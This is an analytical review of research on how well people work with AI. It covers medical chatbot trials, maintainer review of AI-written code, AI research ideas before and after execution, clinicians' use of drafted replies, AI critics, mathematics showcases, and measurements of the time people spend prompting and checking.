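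A second objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. The participants were paid £2.25 to play a patient and had no pain or fear to make them careful. If a chatbot asks where it hurts, a real patient can check, while a participant can only reread the text. But the participants also had a written summary in plain language that contained the decisive facts, whereas a real patient may not know that a long car journey or a skipped injection is worth mentioning. Acting could therefore have made the models' help look either worse or better than in ordinary use. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between groups was fair, although acting may hamper a conversation more than a web search.

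Two trials used newer systems, one of them with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a Google system called AMIE interviewed patients with urgent care appointments and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients were highly satisfied. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was offered to 5,960 American adults and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and more of the agents' users said they felt prepared. This is decent evidence that the design of the conversation matters. But the first study had no comparison group and the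 second had no group without AI, so they can't show whether people do better with these tools than with a search engine.

Exam-style tests leave out what Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the preformulation gap, the distance between a vague, played-down or misdirected complaint and a description that a clinician could use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and interview alone matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

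The researchers tested whether models do this interviewing. Four scripted patients opened with messages like "leg sore maybe pulled it" and revealed the worrying facts over later turns. In July 2026 they ran the scripts on three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate the companies' chatbots. They ran each model once with no special instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the important questions first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

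Without the instruction, the first reply contained home-care advice in 9 of 12 cases, before the patient had answered any questions. All three models gave advice for a strained muscle in the sore leg case, though it later emerged that one calf was swollen after a long journey, which can mean a blood clot. With the instruction, none of the first replies contained home-care advice. The models identified the danger once they had the facts, and with or without the instruction they corrected an unsafe plan in all but one case. In that case, a patient with stomach pain wrote of planning to "drink and sleep", and the model interpreted "drink" as drinking water.

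The scripts revealed the important facts regardless of what the model asked, but in a further test, another AI model played the patient and answered only the questions it was asked. One simulated patient was vomiting, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. The model learned of the diabetes before the patient mentioned skipping insulin in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. So the instruction changed the order of the conversation but didn't reliably lead the models to ask the most important question.

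This is a small demonstration of four cases, each run once. The researchers scored the transcripts themselves, and the final advice was usually cautious. The further test relied on a simulated patient, a method that worked badly in the medical trial. Even so, the demonstration suggests that incomplete first messages were still a problem in mid-2026. Hua and colleagues also cite a larger test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). In more than half of the emergencies in that test, ChatGPT Health advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When the messages included family or friends playing down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

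### What the pooled experiments add

The medical trial is unusual in finding that AI made people worse at part of a task. In the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in October 2026, AI help raised people's performance by a g of 0.53 on average, but left them 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose people score 60 on a test, the AI scores 70 and people with the AI score 66, with a standard deviation of 10. People with the AI then do better than people alone by a g of about 0.6, but worse than the AI alone by about 0.4. They improve because they accept many of the AI's better answers, and fall short of the AI because they overrule or misunderstand others.

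AI assistance improved people's performance more where the AI alone outperformed people alone. This is partly arithmetic, since a stronger AI leaves more room for improvement. It also means a buyer can infer from a high benchmark score that the tool could help users, but not how much it will.

The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone rests on much less evidence. The 171 results that include a score for the AI alone come from 54 experiments, while the average gain over people alone draws on 451. Researchers who test the AI alone may tend to choose tasks it does well, which would make synergy look rarer than it is. For the same reason, adding the two averages together would not reliably estimate how far AI is ahead of people. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained significant. Their 2024 meta-analysis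 of mostly older kinds of AI showed a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two.

The estimated gain over people alone may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, although a standard method for detecting missing studies found none. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest work is underrepresented. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. A second AI system from a different developer checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

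Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. This is relevant to the medical trial because Bean and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online research, so their participants may have been less engaged than a worried patient would be. But the analysis didn't separate the effect of using crowdworkers from the effect of the tasks they usually get, so this explanation is tentative.

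### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks usually combine a complete task description with automatic grading. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. In the actual projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. Maintainers also care whether the change is readable, fits the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

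METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Because this made a rejection weaker evidence of bad code, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

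After the adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had only stylistic faults, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem. Even when METR counted every change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were about half of those from the automatic tests.

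Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. However, the maintainers favoured the models by ignoring missing tests, which they would usually ask a contributor to supply. An earlier METR review used much larger tasks, averaging more than 500 changed lines compared with about 17 in this one. But it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the code.

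Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well, which would make models look worse than they are. To check for this, METR showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected valid code on only one problem, so in this sample passing bad code was the bigger error.

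Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgement in the grading. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task in its FrontierCode series, defining what they would accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and incomplete instructions. For contrast, it quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task asks for a faster version of a software library and specifies which functions to include, which odd cases to handle and how much faster the result must be. A FrontierCode task may mention a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in similar code nearby, and a model that fixes only the one mentioned loses marks.

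| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a new top score of 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails an essential requirement gets zero and the others get partial or full marks, so these scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The standard is also higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found faults in that code. Because METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human-written changes, experienced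 programmers would probably score well below 100% too.

The gap between the best and worst models in the table grew from 10 points to 28 in the new version, whereas involving people in ChatBench shrank the difference between models. Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading along with the instructions, so incomplete instructions may not have caused the wider gap. But both results could be right. A model working alone must interpret an incomplete request without help, and stronger models do this better, while a person working with a weaker model can clarify the request and return faulty work for correction. FrontierCode doesn't include that person, so it also omits the time they would spend reading the code.

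## Studies that show people selected AI outputs

In many tests of AI assistance, researchers generate AI outputs in advance, often filter or rank them, and ask participants to judge the ones that remain. The participants don't have to write prompts, sort through the failures, or act on what they read.

This design measures the quality of an AI system's best outputs well. The researchers can hide who wrote what, which is hard when participants use the tool themselves, and they can put human and AI work side by side. But the ratings don't show how many outputs the researchers threw away, or whether an ordinary user would have kept the same ones. They also don't show whether an output that looks good works when someone uses it.

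### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language) to write one idea each for a new way of prompting AI models. They also had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. About 95% were near-duplicates, which left roughly 1,400. The model ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs, and reviewers saw 49 of the top-ranked ones, or about one in 29 of the distinct AI ideas.

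For a third group of 49, the paper's first author picked the best AI ideas by hand to better estimate the upper limit of their quality. Only 17 of these picks matched the model's, so expert selection changed what reviewers saw. An AI model then rewrote every idea in the same style to hide its origin, and 79 experts reviewed them. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible.

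In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, with 19 ideas from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

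| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is fairly strong evidence that they lost their lead. The evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas is weak, because none of the differences after execution was significant when Si and colleagues used one average score per idea. Some were significant when they counted every review separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

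The reviewers' comments explain part of the fall. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they could see, for example, that an idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" barely improved on a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had hardly mentioned before.

The human ideas went through the same tougher review, though, and their scores fell less. One reason is that the AI was worse at judging what was practical. Six of its 24 ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. No human idea needed that change. One reviewer had praised an AI proposal for its planned analysis with native speakers, and after execution another reviewer criticized the project for having no human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all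 six ideas, the AI scores still fell more than the human ones.

The selection may have contributed too. A model that ranks proposals by how they read will tend to favour ideas whose faults don't show on paper. The study can't test this, because nobody executed a random sample of the unranked AI ideas. The reviewers' first impressions were a poor guide, though, since scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas.

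The sample was small, at 43 projects, and all of the ideas were about prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would propose. People also spent less time carrying out AI ideas than human ones (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Nobody could change an idea's core method, as researchers normally would if their first experiment failed. Even if the result holds, it isn't bad for the AI, since its ideas ended up statistically level with those of paid experts and presumably took far less human time to produce.

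### Drafted replies to patients

A 2023 study in JAMA Internal Medicine compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on a public forum with answers from physicians. Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023) reports that evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons across 195 questions, and rated 78.5% of its answers as good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'.

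Later ratings of forum answers show the same preference. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports that members of the public also rated the chatbot's answers higher, although they rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, satisfied assessors more than 90% of the time on nine of ten criteria, far more often than replies tagged as coming from physicians.

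The physicians' answers were probably a weak baseline, because a doctor on a forum doesn't know the patient and has little reason to write at length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used real questions about medicines, physicians did better than ChatGPT. It can also be hard to hide the source of an answer. Evaluators in that study recognized at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers, perhaps because they were more than twice as long as the physicians'.

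More importantly, nobody in the comparison by Ayers and colleagues (2023) had to check an answer against a patient's records, correct it and send it. The researchers proposed trials in which physicians would edit a chatbot's drafts, and hospitals soon began using such drafts. The software shows a suggested reply next to the patient's message, and the clinician can edit it or start from scratch.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Most were simulations, some with heavily curated output. In one study, two physicians reviewed and lightly edited the AI's replies before 1,455 people rated them. The participants preferred the AI replies to human ones. This finding is useful if a physician will edit every draft, but the comparison leaves out the physician's time.

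In another simulation, eye specialists reported that AI drafts saved them time. Results from live use are less encouraging. The table combines four deployments from Hu and colleagues' review with a longer pilot from a newer review, Wang and Wang's *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026).

| Deployment | Use of the drafts | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine, five weeks | 20% | No change in reading, writing or total reply time |
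| Nurses, assistants and physicians, 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not reported |
| 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not reported |
| Primary care physicians, 10,679 replies | Not reported | Reading time rose, reply time unchanged |
| Longer messaging pilot | 38% | 13 seconds saved per reply on average |

Clinicians ignored most of the AI drafts, and in the deployment with 27 physicians they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Evaluators, however, had preferred a chatbot's answers over physicians' answers almost four times out of five. These results are compatible because an evaluator picks the better of two finished answers, while a clinician who already knows what to say has to decide whether fixing a long draft is quicker than writing a short reply.

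Clinicians also can't safely skip reading the AI's drafts. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. A system can produce drafts like these even if people prefer its output in most side-by-side comparisons.

With the drafts, clinicians' task load score fell from 61 to 47 in the five-week pilot, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*, although measured time did not fall. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. The time saved also depended on who was replying. In the longer pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per reply and clinicians only 3, so a hospital that gave the drafts mainly to physicians would save almost no time.

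Most of these deployments used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and better drafts might change the result. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 selected messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts that the hospital's own systems produced with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them less. This is promising, but the study did not time the editing, and the first generation of drafts had also looked useful in rating studies.

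### Critiques of AI answers

AI can also help people judge the work of other AI systems. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so training can reward faults that raters miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in short summaries. Raters who were shown the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws.

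The researchers tested the critiques on ordinary summaries written by models and people, and on deliberately misleading summaries written by people. Researchers can count how often raters miss a planted flaw because they know it is there, but they can only count the naturally occurring flaws that somebody finds. The critiques helped with both kinds of summary, and raters found the planted flaws about 50% more often.

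McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, which made the bugs harder to spot. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the model's to a human reviewer's more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

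Neither set is a fair sample of the mistakes a reviewer would face. The planted bugs were unusually severe and hard to find. The natural set contained only bugs that an earlier rater had noticed, so it left out every mistake that people had missed. When the contractors compared the critiques, they also had a description of the known bug, which a reviewer at work wouldn't have.

The researchers also looked for missed mistakes by running CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that CriticGPT found real faults. But the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated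 answers in general.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported more false or trivial problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Each false alarm takes time to dismiss, and whether the extra real bugs are worth that time depends on how much harm a missed bug would do. McAleese and colleagues note that their code samples were short and that, in practice, a bug may be spread across many lines of a program.

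More recent work has looked at how AI help changes people's judgement. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants researched an AI model's long answers online, and one group had guidance from the same model. This set-up is closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot to check its own answer is in a similar position, and the model may overlook the same problems both times.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four raters is very weak evidence, but it illustrates a possible drawback that counting detected faults would not reveal. Reviewers who all start from the same critique may agree more because they have stopped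 judging independently, and an organisation that relies on several reviewers to catch different faults would then lose some of that protection.

### Showcases of discoveries

AI companies and their collaborators also publish collections of scientific successes, such as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) and *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026). These are best read as case reports, which in medicine describe what happened to one patient. A case report can show that recovery after a treatment is possible, but not how many patients who had the same treatment failed to recover.

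AI has since proved major results in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, all with computer-checkable proofs. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but a mathematician needs to know that number to judge whether AI is likely to solve a particular problem.

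In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." An early exception came from Google DeepMind. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system in December 2025 on 700 of the more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open.

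The system's own checker kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but useless, because the system had solved a misprinted or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those solutions already existed in the literature, which left five that seemed to be new. Depending on what counts as a success and as an attempt, a press release could have reported any of these rates:

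| Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 technically correct answers | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended question | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended question | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| 5 apparently new solutions | 700 problems | 0.7% |

Even the lower rates need careful interpretation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because it counts finding old proofs as well as producing new ones, and because some of the 700 problems weren't really open. The checker may also have rejected correct answers that nobody looked at.

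The four rates don't include the mathematicians' work. Feng and colleagues found that the hardest step was determining whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five. They judged that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own, and warn that claims about AI "accelerating science" often leave out the time people spend checking answers that turn out to be wrong.

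Newer models do better on much harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 important conjectures in advance, most of them by Erdős, and accepted only proofs that passed a computer check. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at roughly $10,000 per solution. Four other models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five, including a problem that Erdős had worked on since 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

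GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. A showcase that listed only the five solved problems would leave out this difference in reliability.

A larger study shows how much a success rate can depend on the standard of checking. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, ran an AI system on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers. The system flagged 485 answers as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of them solved the problem, a rate of 5.6%. For one set of 420 problems, they counted only solutions that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. Four solutions met that standard, or 1%. For the remaining problems, they relied partly on AI assessments and estimated a rate of about 6%. The 1% is a minimum because some promising answers in that set were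 not checked as thoroughly, and the 6% may be too high or too low.

### When selection is fair

Researchers have good reason to show people selected outputs. Doing so estimates what someone with a good selector could get, and sometimes the product includes the selector. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and a scoring model picked one. A user would never see the other 27, so testing randomly chosen candidates would have understated the tool's benefit. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can reject thousands of failures without anyone reading them. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but that is much less work than checking every proof.

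People select their own work too. Scientists mostly publish the ideas that succeeded, and the experts who each wrote a single idea for Si and colleagues had presumably thought of others and dropped them. Comparing their ideas with random ones from the AI's 28,000 would have been unfair to the AI.

Results from selected AI outputs apply to real use only if users can select outputs about as well, and any estimate of the benefit has to include the time and effort that takes. For research ideas, the only selection method known to work was about 100 hours of experiments. For replies to patients, the selecting is done by clinicians, whose time the drafts were supposed to save. Researchers can measure how much selection contributes by adding a group that sees randomly chosen outputs. Si and colleagues had one group of AI ideas ranked by the model and another picked by an expert, but no random group,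 so we can't tell from their results how much of the AI's early lead came from the ranking.

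## Measurements of the time spent prompting and checking

The analyst in the worked example spent 6 minutes describing each report and 10 minutes checking the draft. Those figures were hypothetical, but researchers have measured how long people spend prompting and checking in several kinds of work. These tasks often take a lot of time, and people are bad at predicting how much. Prompting will probably get faster as people and tools improve, but checking may not.

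### Logs, recordings and thinking aloud

The easiest way to measure the time spent prompting and checking is to log events in the software. A coding assistant's log might record when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it. Logs can cover a very large number of sessions, but *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) points out that they don't capture what the programmer does or thinks between two events, so a 40-second gap before an acceptance could be careful reading or a break from work.

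Screen recordings fill some of these gaps. Researchers, or the participants themselves, label each stretch of video with an activity, such as writing a prompt, waiting or reading output. METR used this method in its trial of experienced programmers.

Some researchers also ask participants to think aloud. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of people who build software by describing it to an AI, matches a transcript of participants' speech to a second-by-second record of eight activities. It also divides waiting into dead time, time spent on something useful and time spent peeking at the result. Talking may change how fast people work, so this method is probably more useful for explaining delays than for timing them.

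Recording which window is open doesn't show whether anyone is reading it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze while they worked with a coding agent, and afterwards rated how thoroughly they had checked its suggestions. Researchers can compare what participants looked at with what they believed they had checked.

### Programmers with Copilot in 2022

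In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. Each participant worked on a set task for up to about 20 minutes, then immediately labelled a recording of the session using a list of 12 activities. The researchers showed the task instructions as images to encourage participants to write their own prompts instead of pasting the text.

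Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything specific to Copilot, including waiting and writing prompts, took 51.5%.

Reading a suggestion replaces some of the time the programmer would have spent writing the code, so the half of the session spent on Copilot wasn't all extra time. The study had no group without Copilot, so it can't show whether Copilot saved time overall, though 17 of the 21 participants thought it had. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot before, so some of the time spent on it may have come from inexperience.

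The study's more lasting result is that logs can badly undercount the time spent checking. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later, for example because Copilot was supplying a function one line at a time. In a log, this looks like a quick decision. For these suggestions, the average checking time was 3.3 seconds when the researchers counted only the time before acceptance, but 15.2 seconds when they included later checks. Even when programmers had checked a suggestion before accepting it, including later checks raised the average from 4 seconds to 7.

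Acceptance rates can mislead for the same reason. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a full check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that remain in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

### The efficiency-gain illusion

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can predict how much time AI will save them. They ran three preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) with 2,691 participants in the US. Each task took under five minutes and had an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat window on the same page.

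In the main experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers randomly chose who had to use the chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. People who imagined help from a highly intelligent person expected to save only about 11 seconds, so general optimism about getting help does not explain the error. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same pattern among 1,237 participants.

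On the easy versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower (70.2 seconds with it, 60.2 without). If the two versions were equally common, the averages imply that AI saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. Results for individual tasks varied more. AI saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 31 seconds on adding seven numbers, but it made people 35 seconds slower at naming the colour that black and white make.

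Participants spent more time on the prompt (48.7 seconds) than on reading and using the answer (37.6 seconds), even though they copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions. They took 66 seconds on average when they pasted the instructions and 102 seconds when they wrote their own prompt, which is longer than the average without AI. Participants chose whether to paste, so other factors may explain some of this difference. But it suggests that the chatbot saved time mainly when someone else had already written the prompt, and few tasks outside an experiment come with one.

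AI made the tasks feel easier. Average effort fell from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, although people had predicted a larger drop. A tired user might care more about the reduced effort than about how long the task takes.

In another of the experiments, 498 people could choose whether to use AI. They used it on 47% of tasks, although people asked in advance had said they would use it on 33%. On the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. More than a fifth of participants used AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

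The third experiment tested whether using AI leads people to use it more. Participants did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI on two further easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Another group filled in a personality questionnaire instead of the first tasks, and used AI about as often as those who had started alone. So the difference came from using AI, and working alone had not put people off it.

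This carryover may not last. One participant explained the choice by saying "I was already using the chatbot". The researchers measured the carryover only within one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would use AI more a week later.

Very short tasks are also close to a worst case for AI. Under the break-even rule, AI can't save time on a task that takes a minute unaided if prompting takes 49 seconds and reading takes 38. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI saves time on an hour-long report. The participants had no personal stake in the answers, and those in the AI group of the main experiment had to use the chatbot even to add 27 and 56. Before comparing times, the researchers also removed wrong and poor answers. These were 4.7% of the unaided answers and 2.3% of the assisted ones, so AI may have improved quality slightly, which the times don't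 show.

The error in people's predictions is more likely to matter in other settings. They seem to have thought about receiving the answer and overlooked much of the work of asking for it and using it. A manager estimating the savings from a new tool could easily make the same mistake.

### How much of a model upgrade comes from better prompts

Some prompting time is useful, because better prompts can produce better results. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on users changing their prompts.

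In their first experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. They had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly gave each person either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. The people with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

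The researchers then ran the prompts written for each model on the other one. Let Q stand for the average quality of the images that a model produces from a set of prompts. The total gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

gain from the model = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

gain from prompting = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont, a task with no single right answer. In both experiments, another group used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt.

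| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain from the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share of the gain from changed prompts | 48% | 7% (not significant) |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | 3% larger (not significant) |

When people were copying a picture, about half of the gain came from their own changes to the prompts. The longer prompts didn't improve results with DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could follow it. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 made the results worse in this task because it often added details or changed the wording, which moved the image away from the target. Someone matching a specific picture has to remove such additions, though a designer with a loose brief might welcome them.

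A laboratory test could understate the benefit of AI in this case. Evaluators who tested a new model only with prompts written for the old one would miss about half of the improvement on a task like the first. Work to a client's exact specification is probably more like that task than like designing a logo from scratch.

Both experiments used image generators that are now old, and measured quality, not time. An AI model judged the logos. Every participant had to submit at least ten prompts, so the results can't show how many an ordinary user would write, or whether the better image would be worth the extra minutes.

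### Teachers' repair work

Pictures and short questions have a clear end point, and the user can usually see whether the result is good enough, but teaching material is harder to judge. In *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia about their use of generative AI, and found that the teachers put a large amount of work into reviewing and repairing its output. According to *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025), a commentary on the study, all of the teachers had already used such tools and felt confident about using them in future.

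EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* reports that one teacher couldn't get the AI to produce material that fitted the legal system of the Australian state of Victoria. Another said the AI's writing "basically sounded like spam". Prompting again often made the text flatter and more generic. The researchers doubt that better prompts would solve many of these problems, and say that much of the repair went beyond double-checking.

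A timed laboratory task would probably miss most of the time teachers spend checking and fixing AI-written material. If researchers asked teachers to produce a worksheet and stopped the clock when it looked finished, they wouldn't record the evening spent replacing examples the class had already seen, or the ten minutes lost in the lesson when a question confused everyone. A grader who didn't know the class might not notice either problem.

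In *Fixing teachers' problems?*, Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) interviewed Swedish teachers about the often hidden labour of using AI tools. They argue that this labour involves social and moral judgements as well as teaching skill. *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026) examines what teachers do when AI tools break down in the classroom.

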